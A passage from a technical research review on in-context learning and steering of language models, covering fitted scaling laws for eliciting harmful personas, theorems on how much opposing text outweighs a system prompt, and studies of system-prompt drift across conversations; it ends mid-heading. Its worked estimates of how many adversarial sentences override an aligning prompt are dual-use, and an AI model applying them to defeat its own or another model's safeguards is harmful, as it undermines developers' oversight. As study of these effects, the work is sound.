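*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025, revised in 2026) measures behaviour directly instead of using stand-ins. It uses 1,000 questions for each of five personas, all of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" One persona is psychopathic, one is Machiavellian, one is narcissistic, and two hold nihilistic views. "Yes" matches the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general preference for one word can't be mistaken for the persona.

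The researchers put 0 to 128 answered questions in the prompt, all answered as the persona would, and recorded the probability that the model answered a new question the same way. They averaged this over 100 random prompts at each of 25 lengths. They also steered the model's activations, with a strength m that could be positive or negative. The fitted formula has four free parameters, a, b, γ and η:

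log-odds of the persona = b + am + γN^(1−η)

Apart from the steering term am, this is the earlier formula for the log-odds after N examples. For each model and persona, the fit used 725 averages, covering 29 steering strengths at every prompt length. The researchers repeatedly left out a few neighbouring strengths, fitted the rest and predicted the missing values. The correlations between prediction and measurement were:

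| Model | All held-out values | Crossover point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not reported |

The formula also worked when the examples taught Llama 3.1 8B to swap the labels in a sentiment test, with a correlation of 0.96. Learning the swap took many more examples than adopting a persona. For traits the model already had, such as openness, the correlation was 0.87.

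These predictions are good for the effect of steering, but they don't show whether the fit extends to longer prompts, because every prompt length in the held-out data was also in the fitting data, at other steering strengths. Testing whether the first 20 examples can predict the 100th would require holding out prompt lengths instead.

The correlations are also weak evidence about rare behaviour. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01 differ by 4.6 nats of log-odds, but both are so close to 0 that confusing them barely lowers the correlation. Wolf and colleagues' estimates of α are even smaller, about one in 66 million or less.

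The paper doesn't list the fitted values of η, so it provides no measured η to use in the formulas for prompt length. It plots its curves against N^(1−η), using an average of the fitted exponents, and reports how well they match. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar formula to models learning an invented network, with separate levels of accuracy before and after the transition. It restricts the exponent to values between 0 and 1, so its fits can't show whether the evidence fades fast enough to have a finite total.

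### Steering as a change of prior

To build the steering vector, the researchers average the model's activations over prompts that show the persona and subtract the average over prompts that don't. Their argument for the term am starts from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If v is the activation vector, the log-odds of the persona are then a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant:

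log-odds = w·v + c

Adding m times the steering vector d changes the log-odds by m(w·d), which is the same for every prompt. Steering therefore acts like a change in b and does not change the evidence from each example. If it did, its effect on the log-odds would grow with the number of examples.

This makes steering useful for testing the theorem about prompt length. A researcher can make the same behaviour rarer by known steps in the same model and measure how many examples it takes to bring it out at each step. Lowering the starting log-odds from −6 to −12, for example, should double the number of examples needed if each one adds the same evidence, and quadruple it if η = 0.5. *Belief Dynamics* predicts the crossovers well, but without the exponents its results don't show how steeply they rise.

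The additive rule holds only for moderate steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, it worked for strengths up to 3 in either direction for the three harmful personas and up to 1.5 for the nihilistic ones. Much stronger steering pushed the answers towards a 50/50 split between Yes and No, even after many examples. The model is probably malfunctioning at that point rather than combining two components. Steering usually worked in only one or a few of a model's layers, and it had no clear effect on the small model phi-4-mini-instruct.

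### A law with constant evidence

The law in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) keeps the evidence per example constant. In the version with two components, let p₁ be the probability that the demonstrated component gives to each example, and p₀ the probability that the alternative gives to it. If the demonstrated component starts with weight ρ, the probability of the next example after n examples is

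[ρ p₁^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) p₀^(Kn+1)] / [ρ p₁^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) p₀^(Kn)]

This is a weighted average of p₁ and p₀, and the log-odds of the demonstrated component are

log[ρ/(1 − ρ)] + Kn log(p₁/p₀)

Each example adds K log(p₁/p₀) of evidence, which corresponds to β. The efficiency coefficient K would be 1 in an exact mixture with identical examples. With ρ = 0.25%, p₁ = 0.9, p₀ = 0.1 and K = 0.1, each example adds 0.22 nats, and the crossover comes after about 27 examples.

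The researchers first tested this law on small models trained from scratch on text from five artificial sources. They fitted it to the start of each learning curve and predicted the rest. For comparison, they fitted a power law, in which the loss falls towards a floor. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability, averaged over five model sizes:

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian law | Power law |
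|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law has an advantage when only the first few examples are available, but the advantage disappears once the fit uses 10% of the curve.

The researchers then fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests included general knowledge, logic, harmful requests and three of the personas in *Belief Dynamics*. Average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, and two other curves fit about as well. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The fits used the whole curve except the last tenth of the context window, so they didn't test extrapolation. The researchers conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but don't claim to have proved that the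 models are Bayesian.

The fitted K suggests that real models are far from an exact mixture. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, K was between 0.026 and 0.067 for the three personas. If the rest of the formula is right, each example provided only 3% to 7% as much evidence as it would in an exact mixture. A prompt length calculated directly from the components' probabilities would then be about 15 to 39 times too short. These figures are rough because K partly trades off against p₀ in the fit, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

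### What post-training changes

The same study compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the starting weight of the harmful behaviours (α in this report), but enough examples in the prompt still brought out each one. The researchers conclude that tuning changed the model's prior rather than its knowledge of the tasks.

The part about learnability is well supported, but the fitted parameters don't support the stronger claim that only the prior changed. K moved too:

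| Behaviour | K before tuning | K after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |

A lower K doesn't necessarily mean that each example carries less evidence, because the evidence is K times log(p₁/p₀). For the personas and their opposites, p₁ was between 0.53 and 0.63 before tuning and at least 0.98 after it. Suppose that for Machiavellianism p₁ rose from 0.62 to 0.99, and that p₀ was 1 − p₁ both before and after tuning. The evidence per example would then rise from 0.08 to 0.31 nats, although K fell by more than half. This would fit Wolf and colleagues' conjecture, but the result depends on the assumed p₀.

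Experiments on the small models suggest that the effect of training depends on its amount and type. A little fine-tuning on one of the five sources mostly shifted the starting weights towards it, while more fine-tuning also damaged the models' knowledge of the other four. Larger models needed more training before their starting weights shifted. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, lowered the probabilities for all five sources, including the preferred one. It also changed the learning curves so much that every law fitted them about three times worse than before.

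### Telling the two laws apart

The power law in these comparisons differs from the formula in *Belief Dynamics*, so its results don't settle whether evidence fades. The *Belief Dynamics* formula and the Bayesian law are closely related mixture formulas. Setting η = 0 in the *Belief Dynamics* formula makes evidence constant, as in the Bayesian law, but the Bayesian law also lets the probability level off at p₀ and p₁ instead of 0 and 1. A combined formula with both limits and a free η would allow a direct test of whether η is zero.

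The existing data may not be precise enough for that test. The table compares a behaviour whose evidence fades at η = 0.5 to two curves with constant evidence. The first curve matches its starting point and crossover, and the second follows its probabilities in the middle of the range more closely.

| Examples | Fading evidence, η = 0.5 | Constant, same start and crossover | Constant, closer in the middle |
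|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 3.4% |
| 16 | 12% | 3.4% | 12% |
| 36 | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 64 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.998% | 99% |

The last column stays within about 8 percentage points of the fading curve, so it could easily be mistaken for it in a fit to ordinary probabilities. But its starting probability is 14 times too high, a difference of 2.7 nats in log-odds. Precise measurements with few or no examples, compared as log-odds, would therefore distinguish the laws much better than more measurements near the crossover.

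Averaging over prompts can also make constant evidence look as if it fades. Suppose half the prompts switch the model abruptly after 16 examples and the other half after 64. The average stays at 50% in between, and a single curve fitted to it would show a slow transition. Both studies fit averages over many prompts, so a positive η might partly reflect differences between prompts. Fitting each prompt's log-odds separately would avoid this.

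With these personas, η is harder to measure in larger models. Llama 3.1 70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, which leaves few points on the curve between the old behaviour and the new. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian law's errors on the three personas were 0.008 to 0.015, compared with 0.014 to 0.018 for the power law. On harmful requests, both laws had errors of about 0.35. The models in these fits all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may learn from a prompt faster. Steering a model away from the persona, or choosing a much rarer behaviour, would spread the transition over enough examples to measure the exponent.

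## How long a system prompt keeps its influence

Theorem 1 assumes that nothing comes before the user's prompt, but most chatbots start with a system prompt, which can favour the well-behaved component P₊ before the user types anything. Two further theorems give conditions under which later text can still outweigh the system prompt, but the amount of text that guarantees this grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. In experiments, system prompts have often lost influence within a short conversation, even when nobody argued against them.

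### Outweighing a system prompt

Theorem 2, also by Wolf and colleagues, puts a system prompt s₀ of |s₀| sentences at the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, some later text then brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. The length of this text in sentences is

n = (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

The first term is the length from Theorem 1. The new constant β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence for P₊ in each sentence of the system prompt. The later text provides at least β nats of evidence for P₋ per sentence, so cancelling one sentence of an average system prompt takes at most β′/β opposing sentences. The square-root term allows for a system prompt that carries more evidence than average, and comes from Cantelli's inequality, as in Theorem 5.

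The final 1 is for a badly behaved sentence at the start of the opposing text. This sentence is necessary because the theorem assumes that P₋ and P₊ differ by β nats per sentence only after a prefix that ends in bad behaviour. The theorem also assumes that every badly behaved sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, whatever comes before it, so the opening sentence can't reduce the weight of P₋.

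The printed theorem has log 1/δ where the proof gives log 1/ε. The printed version can't be right, because the length it gives doesn't depend on how close the score has to come to γ. The error hardly matters in practice, because the two versions agree when δ = ε, and reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 2.3 nats, about a tenth of a sentence at 20 nats per sentence.

With the earlier estimates for agreeableness in Llama 2 13B chat (β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50), log(1/α) = 20 and δ = ε = 0.1, a ten-sentence system prompt gives:

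| Part of the formula | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Length from Theorem 1 | 1.2 |
| Average evidence in the system prompt | 15 |
| Allowance for an unusually strong system prompt | 3.5 |
| Opening sentence | 1 |
| Total | 20.7 |

Rounded up, that is 21 sentences, compared with two without a system prompt. A 50-sentence system prompt would raise the figure to 86.

These figures illustrate the formula but are not good estimates for Llama 2. Theorem 2 requires the divergence of P₊ from P₋ and the variance of the log ratio, both computed over text sampled from P₊. The experiment used text sampled from the badly behaved stand-in and measured the divergence in the opposite direction, which can give a very different number. Wolf and colleagues also give wider ranges elsewhere, of 2 to 3 for β′/β and 0.35 to 1 for σ/β. With those ranges, the result would rise from 21 sentences to between 26 and 43.

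The measured effect was much smaller. When Wolf and colleagues put a default aligning prompt before the opposing text, the chat model's behaviour changed about one sentence later than it did without the prompt. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that the whole system prompt gave only about as much evidence for P₊ as one opposing sentence gave for P₋.

A likely reason is that the theorem assumes the system prompt is a sample of text from P₊, whereas real system prompts consist mostly of instructions. An instruction to be polite is not an example of polite text, and in the training data it may precede rude text almost as often as polite text. A system prompt made of sample conversations would fit the theorem's assumption better and might delay the change longer.

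A system prompt can make a model more resistant to opposing text while leaving its scores on harmless everyday requests almost unchanged, so comparing those scores with and without the prompt doesn't measure this resistance. For example, if a system prompt lowers the log-odds of P₋ from −20 to −50, the scores barely change, but opposing text must add 50 nats instead of 20 to reach even odds. If no opposing sentence can add more than 10 nats, the opposing text must be at least five sentences long instead of two.

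### The model's own replies

In a conversation, the model's replies become part of the text that it conditions on. If a user asks for an insult and the model refuses, the refusal is evidence for P₊ and makes another refusal more likely. Theorem 3 adds up this effect over n replies a₁, …, aₙ. The total amount of user text that guarantees the change is

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β + Σ [ (β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ) + 1 ]

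Each reply acts like a small system prompt that the user has to outweigh. With the same constants, five replies of three sentences each require about 50 sentences from the user, while a single reply of 15 sentences requires about 29. Most of this difference comes from the method of proof, which bounds the evidence in each reply separately and divides the allowed chance of failure among the replies. As a result, the square-root term grows with the number of replies as well as their length.

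The theorem covers the usual case, in which the early replies come from P₊. Averaged over everything the model might write, its own replies don't change the weight of P₋. A reply y multiplies this weight by P₋(y)/P(y), and that ratio averages 1 over replies from P. Suppose P₋ has a weight of 1% and every reply reveals which component it came from. Then 99% of replies reduce the weight to zero and 1% raise it to 100%, so the average stays at 1%.

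If an exact mixture generated both sides of many conversations, each component would therefore have the same average weight after 50 turns as at the start. A neutral partner wouldn't change this, because text that is equally probable under each component doesn't change their odds. If a real model moves steadily away from its system prompt, the cause must be either outside text that favours another component or a departure from exact mixture behaviour, such as giving too much weight to recent text.

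### The information limit

Another argument limits the influence of a system prompt without dividing the model into good and bad components. Suppose a developer picks one of 1,000 system prompts, each equally likely. Someone who reads the conversation but not the system prompt can learn about the choice from the replies. By the entropy ceiling, the replies can reveal at most log 1,000 = 6.9 nats about it. The chain rule divides this total among the tokens y₁, y₂, … of the replies:

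Σ I(system prompt; yₜ | all earlier text) ≤ H(system prompt)

Each term compares two predictions of the next token. One comes from the model, which has the system prompt. The other comes from an ideal observer who knows the model and all 1,000 candidates, and has read the conversation but not the system prompt. The term is the expected KL divergence of the model's prediction from the observer's. The user's messages add nothing to the sum if the user hasn't seen the system prompt either.

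The average influence over 2,000 tokens of replies is therefore at most 6.9/2,000, or about 0.0035 nats per token. That is only about four times the divergence Wu and Xu measured from BF16 rounding alone.

The limit is weaker for long, unusual prompts. For a particular system prompt, the total is at most the prompt's surprisal, which could be 500 nats for a page of text. The average over 2,000 tokens could then be as high as 0.25 nats, and the limit would fall to 0.0035 nats only after about 145,000 tokens.

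The limit applies to the system prompt's total influence, which can occur at any point in the conversation. For example, a rule about refunds has no effect until someone asks for a refund, but it can then determine the answer, however long the conversation has been.

### Why behaviour can stay changed

A model can keep following a system prompt long after the prompt has stopped adding information, because its earlier replies now convey the same instruction. Suppose a system prompt tells the model to answer in either French or English, with equal probability. The choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the first few words of the first reply reveal which language the model chose. If it is French, the observer then predicts French as confidently as the model does, so later terms in the sum are close to zero. But the model is still writing in French, and its predictions are still very different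 from those of a model told to write in English.

Two experiments that both seem to measure "the effect of the system prompt" can therefore give opposite results:

- A researcher can keep the conversation, delete the system prompt and compare predictions for the next token. This measures what the system prompt still adds to the replies.
- A researcher can run the whole conversation again without the system prompt. This measures its total effect, including the part that the replies carry, and the divergence can keep growing with every token.

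The information limit applies only to what the system prompt adds to the replies, and it is not exact. A model without its system prompt may predict worse than the ideal observer, so the measured divergence can exceed the limit.

In *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016), Sharan, Kakade and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If I is the mutual information between everything before a given moment and everything after it, a predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols can come within an average of I/ℓ nats per symbol of one that sees the entire past. They explain that when a prediction is bad, the next symbol contains information about the distant past. That information is now in the recent text and helps with later predictions. Since the total is only I nats, bad predictions can't continue indefinitely.

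The proof uses the chain rule, as the limit for system prompts does. It divides the sequence into blocks of ℓ symbols and shows that the text before a block gives at most I nats of information about the whole block. For a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state controls the output, I is at most the log of the number of states. A choice among 1,000 system prompts is like an unseen state with 1,000 possible values that never changes. If the conversation has no other long-range dependence, predicting from only the latest 2,000 tokens adds an average loss of at most 0.0035 nats per token. Real conversations also contain names, facts and plans, which make I larger.

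Sharan and colleagues also interpret their theorem as a warning that a predictor with a short memory can score well on average while missing the long-range connections that give a story its meaning. They suggest testing predictions at chosen points instead of relying on the average. For system prompts, this means asking questions whose answers depend on the instruction, since most tokens in a long conversation would be the same with or without it.

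### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of the same chatbot different system prompts and let them talk for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's latest message with a question chosen in advance. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1. If the instruction was to reply in French, for example, the score was the probability that the answer was in French. Their benchmark has 100 system prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

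Across 200 conversations with Llama 2 70B chat, the scores fell substantially within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 also drifted. The tested copy also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction. The mixture model would predict this, because the partner's messages are evidence for a different way of writing. But the drift also occurred when the partner had no system prompt, so a competing instruction can't be the only cause.

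Li and colleagues suggest that attention decay contributes to a system prompt's loss of influence. For each new token, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, and the researchers tracked the system prompt's share. If the weight were spread evenly, the share of a 100-token system prompt would fall smoothly, from 10% after 1,000 tokens to 5% after 2,000. In the head they plotted, from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Their geometric explanation is that a model's own tokens stay within a narrow range of directions in its internal space, while a user's tokens introduce new directions.

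They acknowledge that this shows only that drift and attention decay occur together. The attention data come from one head of a much smaller model than the one in the main drift experiment. They also developed a method that increases attention to the system prompt. It gave a better trade-off between stability and performance than repeating the prompt or contrasting predictions with and without it. This somewhat supports their hypothesis, although extra attention might strengthen an instruction regardless of what had weakened it.

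A model can keep following its system prompt even as its attention to the prompt falls. If the prompt tells it to reply in French, for example, it can attend to its own earlier replies and continue in French. Attention to the system prompt should matter most for instructions or facts that earlier replies haven't used yet. Comparing drift on prompts that supply a fact with drift on prompts that set a language would test this.

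### Divergence from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. At each turn, they measured the KL divergence of a test model's predictions from those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. In one task, models had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, using exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while they received new instructions to be more conversational or add a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Some runs included reminders of the original goal.

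To estimate the stable level, they fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

change = a + b × current divergence

The fitted level is −a/b, the value at which the expected change is zero. If the slope b is negative, values above this level tend to fall and values below it tend to rise.

| Model | Level without reminders | Level with reminders | Slope without | Slope with |
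|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4 | 17.6 | −1.43 | −2.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.8 | 15.7 | −1.05 | −1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.96 | −1.25 |

Reminders lowered the fitted level for the 8B model but raised it slightly for the 70B model. The fit for the 8B model with reminders, which produced the figure of 17.6, is inconsistent with a stable level. At its slope of −2.44, the divergence would swing from one side of the level to the other, landing 44% farther from it each turn.

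The slopes near −1 are weak evidence for a force that pulls the model back. Pure noise around a constant divergence would also give a slope of −1, because a high value would usually be followed by an ordinary one. A slow upward trend could give nearly the same slope. With random variation of 4 nats, about what the 70B fit left unexplained, a steady rise of half a nat per turn would give a slope of about −0.9 over eight turns.

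GPT-4.1 is also a doubtful reference. Much of a 20-nat divergence between Llama and GPT-4.1 may come from permanent differences in style rather than drift. Both models read the same conversation, so if they drifted in the same direction, the divergence would stay the same. The models also split text into different tokens, so the result depends on how the researchers match the tokens. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 is an imperfect reference and that another could give different estimates.

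Their evidence that reminders help is better than their evidence for a stable level. In the customer simulations, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three test models. Reminders also raised another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal, from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

### Longer conversations and newer models

A larger study, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026), measured behaviour directly and found a longer decline. The researchers told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 to play a student with ADHD who describes the school day to a friend, and ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four models that could not see the persona instructions rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

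Without any reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It fell fastest at the start, then by about 2.4 points every four turns, and was still falling at the end. The interventions slowed this later decline by different amounts:

| Intervention | Slower decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| General reminder of the persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full persona text again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
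| Instruction about the specific behaviours that had changed | 87% | 18.9 |

Leins and colleagues tested the general reminder and the full text both on a fixed schedule and when triggered by a drop in the score. The triggered reminders had no consistent advantage. The most effective intervention used the ratings to choose what to correct, which suggests that a monitor is more useful for identifying what has changed than for timing a standard reminder.

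A model with a lower score may still have been able to use the persona. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that models could still give answers that fitted the persona when asked directly, even as it faded from their spontaneous conversation. The score may also fall partly because a student has fewer symptoms left to mention after describing the lessons and homework.

Drift in the trained assistant persona followed a different pattern when Ding and colleagues tested models at 12 points in a programming session of 1,242 turns. The drift was often present at the first point and then persisted without growing steadily. Compaction, in which the software summarises older text to save space, didn't reliably remove it. However, the contexts tested were only about 30,000 characters long and the session had 9,643 steps, so the later contexts can't have included the whole session. The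 flat trend therefore doesn't show what happens as the context itself grows.

The number of turns probably doesn't predict drift well unless the subject of the conversation is also known. *The Assistant Axis* found that drift differed between coding and therapy conversations, though it tested models without a system prompt.

The other speaker matters too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and converted each reply into a vector representing its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. They call these regions attractors, although a distinctive final reply doesn't prove that the conversation has stopped changing.

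When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. The influence was often unequal. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual regions, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Models also differed in how well they kept to a side assigned in the system prompt. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions, and some GPT models told to oppose a statement became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive, but it also leaned that way when it had no assigned side, so its persistence may reflect its default view as much as the system prompt.

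### Steady decline or a stable level

Most of these results fit a rapid early change followed by a slower one, but they don't establish a common final level. A bounded score has to stop falling eventually. At 2.4 points every four turns, for example, the student's symptom score would reach zero after about 13 more turns. The levelling off is therefore less informative than how much of the instructed behaviour remains at that point and how long the decline takes. Eight turns are too few to measure either, and even 28 were not enough for the student persona.

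When a model's behaviour levels off during a conversation, the system prompt may still be influencing it, or the model may have returned completely to its default behaviour. To tell which, researchers need to run the same conversation with and without the system prompt and check whether the difference between the two levels off above zero. They can't tell by comparing the model with GPT-4.1, or from a persona score without a baseline for the same model playing no persona.

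The best evidence for lasting control comes from a short exchange that Ding and colleagues inserted to restore the assistant's manner. Its effect showed no detectable decay over the periods they tested. Control exchanges suggested that it reset the tone generally and that its exact content didn't matter. But in the student conversations, the benefit of repeating the persona faded quickly. The average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals that included the full persona text and fell by 5.2 points over those that didn't, although the second figure includes the steep initial decline.

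The difference may come from what stayed in the context. Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after the model's next reply, so it could affect later turns only through that reply. Repeating their experiment with the reminders left in place would show how much of the persona the replies alone can maintain.

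## Checking whether a bound applies

Theorem 1 and its extensions give a prompt length for any model that meets their conditions, but the formulas return a number even for a model that doesn't. Before relying on that number, a researcher should check how the model's replies depend on earlier text, how it combines evidence, how reliable its probabilities for user text are, and whether people will use the same system the researcher measured.

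### Bad text has to come in runs

In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues describe their result more broadly than the theorem allows. They write that, within the limits of their framework, some prompts can trigger "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". Those limits exclude a lot, because Theorem 1 requires a component that stays distinguishable from the rest of the model and behaves badly on average. This is a much stronger condition than a nonzero probability of bad text.

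Suppose a model writes each sentence independently of everything before it. Each sentence has a 1% chance of being an insult, which scores −1, and all other sentences score +1. An insult appears in 63% of the model's 100-sentence texts, so the behaviour is easy to observe. But no prompt makes an insult more likely, so the expected score of a sentence is 0.98 after every prompt.

This example doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because no way of dividing the model gives a useful bound. If P₋ is "texts that open with an insult", α is 1%, but after the opening sentence both components generate text in the same way, so they are no longer distinguishable. If P₋ is "texts made entirely of insults" and a text has N sentences, each insult adds about 4.6 nats of evidence, but log(1/α) is about 4.6N. The theorem then requires a prompt of more than N sentences, which leaves no room for a reply. After N −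 1 insults, the weight of P₋ is still only 1%, the rate at which the model writes insults anyway.

Real models don't write sentences independently. A rude source in the training data tends to stay rude from one sentence to the next, which makes some kind of mixture plausible. But the rate of bad sentences doesn't show how long a prompt must be to bring out more of them. A model that writes only insults in 1% of its texts, and none in the rest, has the same rate as a model in which each sentence independently has a 1% chance of being an insult. A single insult in the prompt is enough to make the first model write more insults, but has no effect on the second.

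A researcher can check whether a bound applies by measuring the rate of bad sentences after two, four and eight other bad sentences, to see whether the log-odds keep rising. Measuring the rate after only one is not enough. Suppose a model's insult rate is 1% after a polite sentence and 30% after an insult, and nothing earlier matters. Insults cluster strongly in this model, but no prompt can push the expected score below 0.40.

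### The martingale test

Formulas that use only the number of examples assume that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change the sequence's probability, as with tosses of a biased coin. De Finetti's theorem states that, under mild conditions, an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of components that each produce the items independently.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which means that, given the first n items, the forecast for the next item equals the forecast for any later one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by showing a model 50 coin tosses and having it continue the sequence many times. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.6 on toss 51, 60% of its continuations should also have heads on toss 75. Otherwise its forecast has changed without any new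 information. They also checked whether a toss is as strongly correlated with much later tosses as with the next one.

With 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. With 100 further tosses, more results fell outside it. On numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. They acknowledge that long continuations are a harsh test, because small errors accumulate. If the chance of an error at each step is 1%, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100.

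Failing the martingale test doesn't refute Theorem 1, because the theorem's components can be any distributions over text. One component might produce a run of heads followed by a run of tails. A mixture containing it can fail the test even though Bayes' rule still gives its components' weights exactly. However, a failure counts against the simpler laws in which each example carries the same evidence wherever it appears.

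### Shuffling the examples

Shuffling the examples is an easier check because it doesn't require sampled continuations. A researcher puts the same examples in, say, 16 random orders and compares the log-odds of the behaviour after each. If reordering changes the log-odds by 2 nats but an extra example adds only 0.3, the number of examples predicts the behaviour poorly. This check works for lists of answered questions but not for conversations, where the order affects the meaning.

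A model can pass the shuffling check and still fail the martingale test, as *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 when heads are ahead, 0.5 after a tie and 0.1 when tails are ahead. The order of the past tosses doesn't affect its forecast. But after two heads and a tail, its forecast for the next toss is 0.9, while its forecast for the toss after that averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

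Real models do react to order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction but may cost little. They measure error as the KL divergence of the ideal Bayesian prediction from the model's, and prove that

average error of single orders = error of the averaged prediction + cost of using one order

After 256 coin tosses, the average error was 0.014 nats for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.008 for the 14-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, averaging the smaller model's predictions over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced its loss by only 0.002 nats. The gain was much larger, 0.10 nats per token, when the model answered factual questions from a set of retrieved passages. Chlon and colleagues attribute the effect to positional encoding, the part of a transformer's input that marks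 each token's position. Small transformers without it gave the same prediction in every order, to within rounding error.

A small average error is less reassuring for rare behaviour. An order that makes a one-in-a-million behaviour a hundred times as likely adds only about 0.0001 nats to the error, so researchers should instead compare the behaviour's log-odds under each order.

### Forgetting and reasoning

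Models may also give less weight to older evidence. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models 100 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. An ordinary Bayesian calculation didn't match the models' forecasts, but a version that multiplied all earlier evidence by a discount factor d at each toss sometimes matched almost perfectly. The fitted d ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models. This limits the total weight of the evidence to 1/(1 − d), which is between 1.4 and 11 tosses, however long the sequence, though Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight.

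If the same discounting applied to a rare behaviour, its effect would depend on whether the starting log-odds were discounted too. Suppose they are −20, each sentence adds 5 nats, and the discount factor d is 0.47, as in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If only the evidence is discounted, it never adds up to more than about 9.4 nats, so no number of these sentences brings out the behaviour. In Gupta and colleagues' formula, the starting log-odds are discounted as well, so the total would be −4.4 after one sentence and +2.9 after two. Without any discounting, it would take four sentences to reach zero. The coin experiment can't show which case applies to a rare behaviour, and a changing coin may itself cause a model to discount old tosses.

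Larger models are not consistently closer to Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pretrained models updated their beliefs more coherently. In *BayesBench* (2026), models usually adjusted their estimates in the right direction after each coin toss, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often became too confident. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests belief updating without needing the correct answer, by regressing the change in a model's stated belief on its starting belief. The slope should be zero, because a starting belief shouldn't predict which way new evidence will move it.

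Written reasoning greatly improves the results. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented world of protein classes, with every probability stated, and asked for updated probabilities after each experiment. Without reasoning, all five models diverged substantially from the correct answer. With reasoning, the three that supported it came close to the exact answer. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well once it could run code.

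These results show that a model can apply Bayes' rule to a problem it is asked to solve, but not that its own manner follows the rule as rude sentences accumulate in a prompt, which the mixture bounds require. The written reasoning also adds text to the prefix, so a β measured without it may not apply. A researcher can't simply ask the model for its probabilities either. For nearly every combination of model and basic probability rule, the forecasts that Filbry and colleagues collected across separate chats broke the rule in more than half the scenarios.

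### What the probability of user text means

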